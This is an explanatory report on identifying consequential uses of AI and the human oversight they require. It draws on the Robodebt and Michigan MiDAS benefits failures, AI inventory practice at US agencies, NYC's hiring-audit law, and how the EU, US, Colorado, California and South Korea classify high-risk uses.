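# Consequential Uses of AI: How to Identify Them and What Human Control They Require

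## What makes a use of AI consequential

A use of AI is consequential when it can materially affect a person's rights, safety, money or access to services. Screening job applicants, scoring loan applications, deciding benefit claims and steering a car all qualify. Most of what organisations do with AI, such as drafting emails, summarising meetings and searching their own files, does not. Lawmakers in several jurisdictions attach extra duties to consequential uses, above all some form of human control over the result. To meet those duties, an organisation first has to work out which of its uses they cover.

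Whether a use of AI is consequential depends on what people do with the output, and the technology itself gives little indication of that. Suppose a benefits office licenses a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that can write, summarise and classify. The communications team uses it to sort staff contributions to a newsletter into news, events and notices. The claims team uses it to read benefit applications and recommend whether to pay. The model, the supplier and perhaps even the error rate are the same, but the errors have different effects. An editor can move a misfiled notice, while a family may miss the rent if the model misreads a payslip.

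For this reason, regulators classify the use. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum to US federal agencies usually cited as M-25-21, reserves its strictest rules for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use must meet both conditions, the effect on people and the weight of the output in the decision. It can still qualify when a person makes the final decision. Some laws also regulate models themselves, as the EU does with general-purpose models, but those duties fall on the companies that build the models and do not determine whether the claims team's use is consequential.

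In this report, the provider is whoever develops an AI system or puts it on the market (some US laws say "developer"). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions or operations, here the benefits office. The output is whatever the system produces: a recommendation in this case, elsewhere a score, a ranking, a text or a physical action. The affected person is the person the deployer makes a decision about or the action affects. Here that is the claimant, but with a self-driving car it can be a pedestrian who never applied for anything. An adverse outcome is a decision that refuses, ends, reduces or worsens something the affected person sought or had.

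Human oversight means all the arrangements by which people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system, from a monthly audit to an off switch. Human review is one form of oversight, in which a person examines an individual case before or after the decision takes effect. If that person departs from the system's output or stops its action, that is an override. An appeal is a challenge by the affected person that leads the deployer or an outside body to reconsider the decision. An office can have some of these without the others. If its caseworkers open every file but never override the system, the review may be nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but does not change outcomes when the output is wrong.

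Two public failures show why regulators worry about these uses in particular. Both involved benefits systems that used software far simpler than a language model.

### Robodebt

Australia adjusts many benefits according to what the recipient earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, its Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to find recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of an investigation into six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked. The system took a person's annual employment income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and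 invited them to rebut this. If they could not, the department demanded repayment.

In a hypothetical case, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then has no work and claims a benefit for the other 13. The annual income of A$13,000 averages to A$500 a fortnight. Because the student truthfully reported no income while on the benefit, the system calculates A$500 of undeclared income for each of those 13 fortnights. The tax data and the arithmetic are correct, but the conclusion is false. Averaging works only for people with steady pay, and the Federal Court of Australia observed in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent work.

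Inaccurate income averages might have done limited harm if they had only prompted caseworkers to investigate. Robodebt turned them into debts by requiring recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, for income years as far back as 2010–11. Normally, the creditor has to prove that a debt exists. Recipients who did not respond were treated as owing the money.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) reports that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by docking later benefits and taking money from bank accounts. The government eventually admitted that it had no legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. It promised refunds and agreed in 2021 to pay a further A$112 million. In June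 2026, after a public inquiry uncovered new evidence, the court set that settlement aside and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation.

The case is more troubling because Australia had checks in place. Recipients could appeal, and the administrative tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions, but the department kept using it for everyone else. The Ombudsman investigated and in April 2017 found the scheme consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since concluded that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended that wherever government automates decisions, there should be a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of the process. It also recommended opening the business rules and algorithms to independent experts,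 and asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and automated an accusation. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, opened for claimants in October 2013. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, who called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", described how it worked:

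1. The software compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came in time, the system recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even from a claimant who denied any intent.
4. It issued notices that demanded the overpaid money plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and allowed 30 days for an appeal.
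5. If the claimant neither appealed nor paid, it moved to intercept tax refunds, after which the agency could garnish wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no programming that could establish it. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first-named plaintiff, had been off benefits for ten months when the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer, and a year later the agency charged her $7,095 in overpaid benefits and $28,380 in penalties. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's notifications, but an unread message is poor evidence of fraud.

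The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and then rechecked the old ones. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results. The program alone had resolved 40,195 of the cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. In another 22,589 cases, which the program had started and then passed to an investigator, the agency reversed 44%. Human involvement thus went with a much lower error rate, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Staff could also decide cases by applying the software's logic trees, which were fixed chains of rules, and a person who follows the program's rules will tend to repeat its mistakes.

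A widely circulated higher figure, 93%, comes from an earlier check of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered, and the completed review supersedes it. A reversal does not mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. In others, the wage data were at fault. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, which was the same mistake Australia made. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the 6,872 reversals in one batch to this practice. Staff had taken some part in the cases in that batch.

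Claimants had a right of appeal, but few used it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that it later had to review because nobody had appealed. Some people learned of the fraud finding only after the appeal deadline. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, however, a federal appeals court held two agency supervisors immune from suit because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money. The court left open whether the forms were constitutional. Separately, the State of Michigan (2022) agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over seized wages and tax refunds.

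Neither scheme would count as AI under M-25-21, which excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. Both are still relevant to AI, because the damage came from a weak inference, a default that went against the person, and collection that started automatically. A deployer can just as easily build all three around a language model, and it will be harder to trace how the model produced a given output than to trace a logic tree. An organisation that checks only systems that meet a legal definition of AI would have missed both schemes.

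### The legal lineage

Legal limits on such decisions are much older than either scheme. A bill before the French Senate in the 1977–78 session, which became France's data protection law, barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and the law barred administrative and private decisions based on such a profile alone. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 kept a version of it. Because of the word "solely", a deployer could argue that any human participation took a decision outside the rule. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making of 2019 graded federal systems by impact and required more human involvement at the higher levels. The EU AI Act of 2024 lists "high-risk" uses and places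 duties on providers and deployers. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI in federal agencies. M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025 and combined the two categories into one, "high-impact", a term South Korea's statute also uses as a category. Over these five decades, the rules have spread from fully automated decisions to those a person makes with a machine's help.

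### A running example

The benefits office from the opening is a hypothetical agency that decides 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, the tool recommends approval or refusal.

| Tool's recommendation | Claims | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 20% |
| Approve | 8,500 | 8,330 | 170 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,530 | 470 | 4.7% |

If the office follows every recommendation, it makes 300 wrongful refusals each month, denying the benefit to people who are entitled to it, and 170 wrongful approvals, paying people who are not.

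The provider could truthfully advertise that the tool is right 95.3% of the time, or that it fails only 3.5% of the 8,630 claimants who are entitled to the benefit (the 8,330 correct approvals plus the 300 wrongful refusals). Neither figure is much use to someone who has been refused, because one in five refusals is wrong. The rates in the right-hand column matter most for deciding where to put human reviewers. A reviewer who opens files at random will find an error in one in five refusals on average, compared with one in fifty approvals.

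The two errors are also discovered differently. A wrongly refused claimant goes without money at once and has a reason to complain, although Michigan's figures suggest that many such claimants never will. A wrongly approved claimant has no reason to complain, so the office will find those errors only if it checks a sample of approvals. The public budget bears the cost at first, but it can fall on the claimant later if the office notices the error and asks for the money back. A real office would not know any of these figures on the day it switched the tool on. To estimate them, it would need experienced staff to decide a sample of claims without seeing the tool's recommendations.

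### The questions a deployer must answer

The order of the questions matters because each answer determines whether the next question applies and how much work it deserves. The review of the newsletter sorter ends at the second question, apart from a short note at the fourth recording why it ended there. The review of the claims tool covers all seven questions.

1. Where does the organisation use AI, and which decisions or actions does each output feed?
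2. Could a wrong decision or action seriously affect someone's rights, safety, money or access to services?
3. How much of the decision rests on the output?
4. If the organisation concludes that a use is low-impact, what written evidence supports that conclusion, and who answers for it?
5. Which form of human control suits the stakes, given what reviewers can realistically catch?
6. Do the reviewers have the time, information and authority to override the output, and do they in fact do so when it is wrong?
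7. How does the affected person learn of the decision and challenge it, and how does the organisation find everyone else who suffered the same error?

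## Listing an organisation's AI uses and tracing each decision

An AI inventory lists every way an organisation uses AI and records what happens to each output. Each entry should cover one use, even when several uses run on the same product. The benefits office needs separate entries for the newsletter sorter and the claims tool.

### Finding the uses

Purchasing records are a natural place to start, but they miss many AI uses. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The inventory had omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly from biometric data. IRS officials said they had not known that the contractor used AI. A keyword search of the contracts might not have revealed it, because contracts tend to describe the result the buyer wants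 and may not mention the technology. An official who tried such searches still thought them feasible, and GAO suggested that AI specialists help choose the search terms. In new contracts, the buyer can require suppliers to disclose any AI they use.

Purchasing records don't show AI that a supplier adds to software the organisation already owns. Someone therefore has to check the settings and release notes of existing systems, above all those that hold files on people. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the inventory rules for US federal agencies, requires them to list AI embedded in other systems, whoever built it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also tells agencies to include a use when they are unsure.

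Staff use of general assistants is harder to find and far more common. OMB lets agencies report 20 everyday uses collectively, including first drafts, meeting transcripts and summaries of long reports, but any high-impact use needs its own entry. Summarising a consultant's report and summarising a claimant's medical file are almost the same technical task, so the survey question "Do you use an assistant?" will not distinguish them on its own. It is better to ask staff which decisions about people they have used an assistant for, and what they did with its answer.

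Automated workflows are scripts and rules that pass an output from one program to the next with no person in between. Staff often build these themselves, which leaves no purchase record. The inventory should include them even when they contain no AI, since Robodebt and MiDAS were both systems of this kind.

As a final check, the organisation can list the decisions it makes about people, such as refusing, suspending, investigating, recovering money, hiring and dismissing, and ask the team responsible for each one which software processes the file. The IRS knew that taxpayers had to pass an identity check, even if it did not know how the contractor ran it.

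Some omissions are deliberate. The IRS's criminal investigators left out several contracted tools that gather online information for building cases. They said the rules on commercial tools had been unclear, and that they might have held entries back to avoid revealing sensitive information to outsiders. GAO's solution was a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive uses. Other staff knew about the inventory but did not realise that it covered contracted AI, so a request for entries should state that it does.

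### Writing the entry

The core of an entry is the chain from the input to the output, then to the person or program that acts on the output, and finally to the effect on the affected person. OMB's form covers parts of this chain. Agencies describe the problem, the outputs, the supplier, the data and any demographic variables the system uses. For deployed high-impact uses, they add the possible impacts, testing, monitoring, a fail-safe and an appeal process. But the form has no field for who or what acts on the output, and without that information a deployer cannot judge how much a decision depends on the output.

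A complete entry for the hypothetical claims tool could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and owner | Claims recommendation tool; head of the claims team |
| Status | In operation |
| Provider and product | General-purpose language model under licence; the office wrote the instructions and connected the model to its case system |
| Provider's stated purpose | General office work, including document review; no limit or exclusion for benefits decisions (copies of the contract, instructions and sales material on file) |
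| Input | Application form, payslips and other documents from the claimant; the eligibility rules |
| Output | Recommendation to approve or refuse, with a short reason |
| Who acts on it | A caseworker, who sees the recommendation beside the file and records a decision |
| What then happens automatically | The payment program pays approved claims; the letter program sends refusals |
| Effect on the affected person | A refused claimant goes without the money at once; a wrongly approved claimant may have to repay it later |
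| Volume and errors | 10,000 claims a month; about 300 of 1,500 recommended refusals and 170 of 8,500 recommended approvals are wrong (estimated from claims that staff decided without seeing the recommendation) |
| Connected components | Payslip reader |
| Other uses of the output | Monthly statistics for managers |
| Provisional classification | Consequential; full assessment to follow |
| Next check | In 12 months, or earlier if something material changes |

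The row on automatic steps needs the most careful checking, because the person filling in the form often knows only their own part of the process. In Michigan, a discrepancy in wage records could lead, several programs later, to the seizure of a tax refund.

Real entries often contain much less detail. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries in the IRS inventory. Over a quarter of uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development. The IRS had lost staff and was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none. This is a reasonable way to start a list, but an organisation needs more than a use's name to classify it.

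### Intended purpose and changes to it

The provider's stated purpose belongs in the entry because it affects whether the EU's AI Act classes the system as high-risk. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. If that purpose includes one of the Act's listed uses, the system is normally high-risk, though there are some exemptions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules but are not binding. The EU has postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027.

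General-purpose systems are hard to classify by intended purpose because their providers advertise them for almost everything. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. On this reading, the benefits office's model is high-risk from the start, and its provider has to meet the duties that apply to providers of high-risk systems.

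If the provider had clearly ruled out benefits decisions in all its material and the office had used the model for them anyway, the office would have changed the intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer that turns a system into a high-risk one in this way can take on the provider's duties, including making the system comply with the Act before putting it into service. A deployer can also take on those duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

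Documents the office did not write can therefore determine whether the main burden stays with the provider or moves to the office, even when the same caseworkers do the same work, so the entry should include copies of those documents. It is less clear how much a deployer must do before it has changed the system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. A caseworker who once pastes an application into a chat window is a borderline case, while a claims team that does so every day is much closer to having put the system to a new purpose.

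### Several components and one decision

Under paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, components that jointly have a material influence on an individual decision count as a single system, and each loses any exemption it might have had on its own. Suppose the office splits the claims tool into three programs. One reads the income from the payslips, another compares it with the legal limit, and the third drafts a reason for approval or refusal. The assessment has to cover the payslip reader too, even though someone could plausibly call it clerical.

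The same principle covers AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. For example, an agent might fetch a claimant's wage records, send a questionnaire and close the claim when no reply arrives. Each step looks routine, but together they decide the claim. The entry should therefore describe the whole sequence, including what the agent has permission to do.

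Paragraph 76 keeps this from covering every program an organisation uses. A procedural function can still qualify for exemption if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. A tool that only works out which office should handle an application falls outside the benefits category altogether. One rule of thumb is whether an error in the component could change the result for the claimant. A misread payslip could, so the payslip reader belongs in the claims tool's entry.

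### When statistics become decisions about a person

People may also put an output to a new use after the assessment. The claims tool's monthly statistics are harmless while managers use them to plan staffing, but they become part of a decision about individual claimants if an investigator uses them to choose whom to check for fraud.

The US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, issued the memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) in August 2026. The memorandum considers aggregate analysis of completed hiring generally not high-impact, because it produces no decision about an individual. If an agency later uses the results to inform a decision about an identifiable person, that is a separate use and needs its own assessment. If the analysis suggests an error in one person's case, the agency should refer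 the matter to its existing correction or audit process and not act directly on the output.

The IRS and GAO disagreed over a similar change. The IRS had developed a tool to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units then used it to select returns to audit for suspected non-compliance. The IRS listed all these uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO thought separate entries would let the agency examine the risks in each setting and decide whether each use was high-impact. GAO has the better argument, because the units dealt with different groups of taxpayers and a tool that works well for one group may work badly for another.

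### The US federal inventory

The latest consolidated US inventory, for 2025, appeared in April 2026. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), it lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, and agencies labelled 445 of them (12%) high-impact. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those. The 3,611 uses include planned and retired ones, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number in operation or on trial at 1,818. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not take part in the inventory.

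Published growth figures differ. Government Executive reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100. Part of the growth also comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but the agency told the news site FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA had begun to report research and development uses.

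The high-impact count is even less reliable, because each agency applies the label itself. Agencies concluded that 110 uses on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes were not high-impact, often reasoning that the output was not a "principal basis" for a decision. The health department labelled very few of its uses high-impact, although the definition explicitly covers effects on human health.

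Agencies also changed some labels around 3 April 2026, when they had to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Environmental Protection Agency had removed the high-impact label from a records management system, and that the Energy Department had removed it from two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory. These changes may well be right, since it seems odd to call every use of an office assistant high-impact. But an agency that removes a label just as the safeguards become mandatory needs to give its reason in writing.

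An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. FedScoop found very few waivers. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. But the department had classified that tool as not high-impact, so the review was not required.

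The Small Business Administration had problems with both listing its AI uses and classifying them. GAO (2026) reports that the agency published its first inventory only in March 2026, and that officials could not establish why it had published none before. In September its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed and that the agency accepted all six recommendations, including a better process for collecting and classifying uses. Because auditors found missing uses at both this agency and the tax agency, the federal total is probably too low.

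### New York City's hiring law

Federal agencies have auditors who can look for missing entries, but under New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, private employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. An employer that uses a covered hiring or promotion tool must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and race. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

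Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the first six months. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% of those companies use software to track job applicants, which often includes automated screening. Companies without a published audit are not necessarily breaking the law, since some of that software falls outside it and some of the companies may not hire in the city. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law or has concluded that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues called this problem "null compliance" in an earlier study, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise.

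The published results have the same weakness. In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is mildly reassuring about those tools, but the employers had in effect chosen to be in the sample. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many of the tools they studied could have ratios below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

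Enforcement did not make up for self-selection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews. The city has a similar problem with its own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) notes that it relies on its agencies to report them.

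An organisation can avoid null compliance in its own inventory by listing every tool it considers outside a law, with the reason and the name of the person who decided. An auditor can then check each exclusion, but if a tool is missing from the inventory, the auditor cannot tell whether someone excluded it or nobody assessed it.

### When to look at an entry again

The IRS requires staff to check each entry at least once a year and whenever a change makes it inaccurate. Kupor's model wording for agencies adds a more demanding condition: they should revisit a decision that a use is not high-impact if testing or an audit shows that human review is not working as documented. For the claims tool, any of these events should reopen the entry:

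- The provider replaces or updates the model, or changes its stated purpose.
- The office changes the eligibility rules, the instructions to the model or the documents it receives.
- Another team starts to use the output, or someone applies the statistics to individual claimants.
- A step that a caseworker used to take becomes automatic.
- Caseworkers almost never override a recommendation, even though samples still show errors.
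- Several complaints or successful appeals point to the same mistake.

Whoever owns the entry should watch the work from time to time as well as update the form. The supplier will tell the office about a new contract or model version, but the office may not hear that a busy team has stopped opening the files.

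## Testing whether the effect on people is serious enough

Once an inventory entry shows where an output goes, the organisation has to judge how badly an error could hurt someone. Lawmakers define which uses are serious enough either with a closed list of those uses or with a general test, which describes the kind of effect that counts and leaves whoever applies it to identify the uses.

The EU AI Act relies on a closed list for most decisions about people. Its Annex III names eight areas and classes only certain uses within each as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe the list as exhaustive, and changing it takes a formal legal procedure. A provider can therefore look up its product and get a fairly quick answer. But the list omits harmful uses that lawmakers did not foresee or could not agree on. It includes life insurance but not home insurance, although a family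 that cannot insure a house may be unable to get a mortgage.

A list also gives companies a reason to relabel what they do. The draft treats ordinary loans as essential services and holiday loans as non-essential, so a lender could gain by presenting its scoring tool as one for holiday loans. To prevent this, the Commission requires the provider to prove to the regulator that the tool serves only non-essential purposes. A tool that serves both essential and non-essential purposes is high-risk.

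Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers solely automated decisions that have a legal or "similarly significant" effect on a person. A general test like this can cover uses nobody foresaw, but careful people will disagree about which effects are significant. The deployer usually decides first and has an interest in finding that an effect is minor, and outsiders cannot easily check the deployer's judgment.

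### Six rules compared

Most newer rules combine the two methods. M-25-21, the memorandum for US federal agencies, has a general definition and a list of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they show otherwise. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces the state's 2024 AI law and imposes duties from 1 January 2027, names seven "covered domains" and adds a test of effect for prices and other terms. California's privacy regulations define a "significant decision", and their duties for automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list of areas with a general condition.

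| Rule | What it covers | Required effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Listed uses in eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment, management of workers and access to self-employment; essential private and public services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; justice and democratic processes | None beyond being on the list, though a provider can claim an exemption for some systems that pose no significant risk |
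| M-25-21 | Six interests: civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; strategic assets. Presumed purposes include safety-critical infrastructure, moving robots and vehicles, medical diagnosis, police risk assessments, federal benefits and federal hiring | "Legal, material, binding, or significant" |
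| Colorado | Education; employment; buying or renting a home; financial and lending services; insurance; health care; essential government services and public benefits | The decision relates to access, eligibility, selection or compensation. Prices and other terms count if they are likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access |
| California | Financial and lending services; housing; education; employment, contract work and pay; health care | The decision provides or denies one of these |
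| GDPR, Article 22 | Any field, if the decision is solely automated | Legal or similarly significant |
| South Korea | Energy; drinking water; health care; medical devices; nuclear facilities; biometric analysis in criminal investigations; hiring, lending and similar assessments; transport; decisions on public services; assessment of school pupils; further areas by decree | A significant effect on, or danger to, life, physical safety or fundamental rights |

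In Colorado, a decision about a covered domain is consequential whatever its result. It is also an "adverse outcome" if it denies, ends, revokes or materially reduces what the person sought or had, or if it sets materially worse terms than similar people receive and those terms are likely to limit access. The deployer must tell everyone that it uses the technology, but only people who receive an adverse outcome are owed an explanation of the result and may ask for human review. If the hypothetical benefits office follows every recommendation of its claims tool, it makes 10,000 consequential decisions a month, and the 1,500 refusals are adverse outcomes. An approval for much less money than the claimant asked for could also be one.

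Unlike the other rules, M-25-21 protects organisations as well as individuals. But it also has large gaps, because it excludes AI that is part of a national security system and most AI that agencies use for basic or applied research.

The rules disagree most sharply about whether human involvement should affect a system's classification. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by requiring a person to approve the result. The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight because the system is high-risk. Human involvement can affect the classification only when the provider claims an exemption for minor or preparatory tasks. By contrast, guidance from South Korea's science ministry treats human intervention in the final decision as a reason not to classify a system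 as high-impact.

The same claims tool could therefore be high-risk in the EU but fall outside the Korean category if a caseworker signs each decision. The Korean approach saves effort where caseworkers really decide, but where their review is nominal, it exempts the office from duties that might have exposed the problem. An organisation will get a more honest answer if it judges the effect on people first and tests separately how much weight the output carries.

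### Rating the effect

An assessor can start by supposing that the output is wrong and nobody notices, then write down what the affected person would lose, for how long, and whether anyone could restore it. The assessor should leave out human reviewers at this stage, because assuming they catch the errors would make every reviewed use look harmless.

The Commission has published a more structured method for EU-funded AI researchers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that researchers use a four-level scale to rate likelihood and severity for each right separately. They give no numeric scores and do not average across rights.

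Averaging would mislead in the case of the claims tool, which wrongly recommends refusal for 300 claimants a month, only 3.5% of those entitled to the benefit. An assessor who averaged the low likelihood of error, the mild effect on privacy and the severe loss of income might rate the overall effect as moderate, even though it is severe for each of the 300 families. A low error rate is a good reason to prefer one tool to another, but it doesn't measure how seriously each error affects people.

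Delay can be as serious as refusal. The European Commission's draft treats a tool that prioritises income support applications as high-risk, because the order affects when people get the money. The same applies to a tool that allocates scarce home care hours among people who all qualify for them. Favourable decisions can also have serious effects, since an office may later reclaim a benefit it should not have paid.

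Some effects are too small to count even in a sensitive area. Annex III covers decisions about working conditions, but Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that under the draft such decisions must reach a "threshold of significance". Assigning shifts based on workers' past punctuality reaches that threshold, but deciding who sits in which office or when people take lunch does not.

An assessor may have to look closely at how a system is used to tell whether its effect on people is serious. In one of the European Commission's examples, a delivery platform tells couriers where it expects high demand. This is not high-risk as long as couriers can ignore the suggestion, the platform keeps no record of who followed it, and ignoring it never reduces their access to later work. If the platform starts giving the best jobs to couriers who comply, the same message begins to affect their income.

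At the other extreme, a few uses are so harmful that the EU bans them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. An organisation should check that list first, because human review does not make a banned use lawful.

### Credit and fraud

The EU's credit category covers tools that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies, so it excludes tools that analyze only company accounts. According to the draft, a person's credit evaluation often determines whether they can get a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract.

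This line is hard to draw for small businesses. The draft counts sole traders as natural persons, yet the category excludes a tool that scores the owner of an unincorporated business if it uses only business data. It also excludes assessments of an owner who backs a company's loan, on the ground that the company is the main beneficiary. But a test of effect should depend on who bears the loss rather than who receives the money, and an owner who has pledged a house has as much at stake as any consumer. M-25-21 handles this better because the interests it protects include a company's access to credit.

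The EU Act's rules on fraud detection also vary by sector. A tool whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud falls outside the credit category, even if the lender later uses its output to assess the applicant. The European Commission distinguishes spotting a forged payslip from judging whether someone can repay. Benefits have no such exception, so a tool that flags sickness-benefit applications for a human fraud investigator is high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Life and health insurance have no fraud exception either, although a genuinely separate fraud-detection system can fall outside the insurance category.

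The Colorado General Assembly excluded activities relating to fraud-prevention technology in every domain. Its definition of automated technology is otherwise very broad and does not require machine learning, so it could cover a rule-based system like Michigan's MiDAS. But the operator of such a system could argue that the law did not apply because of the fraud exclusion.

An internal assessment should count a fraud tool as consequential even where the law exempts it, because a wrongly flagged applicant loses the loan or benefit, just like someone rejected by an eligibility tool, and also comes under suspicion. One fair reason to treat fraud tools differently is that a detailed explanation can teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. But the Colorado law separately allows deployers to withhold explanations that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes, so lawmakers could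 have relied on that narrower protection and left the other duties in place.

### Insurance and personalised prices

Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include long-term care insurance, personal pensions, accident and sickness cover, and policies that repay a mortgage if the borrower dies. Car and home insurance are not covered. The category exists because a mistake in life or health cover can damage someone's health and livelihood and exclude them financially. This justifies the inclusions better than the omissions, because a driver who needs a car to get to work can also lose their livelihood if they can't afford the premium.

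More strangely, the draft also omits claims handling, so a tool that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay, is not high-risk. The Commission argues that handling claims is a different activity from assessing risk or setting a premium, but concedes that the result might affect a person's enjoyment of the insurance. This is a defensible reading of the words "risk assessment and pricing", but it is hard to accept as a measure of harm, since a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery may be worse off than one who pays a higher premium. Colorado's law covers all insurance and expressly includes claims. California's regulations leave insurance out, though earlier drafts included it.

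Pricing is hard to judge because almost any price difference disadvantages someone. Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that only sets the price of credit is not high-risk, even if it uses a credit score. If one integrated system both assesses the borrower and sets the price, the whole system is high-risk. A lender might try to avoid this classification by splitting the work between two programs, but the draft's rule on components that jointly influence a decision limits how well that can work.

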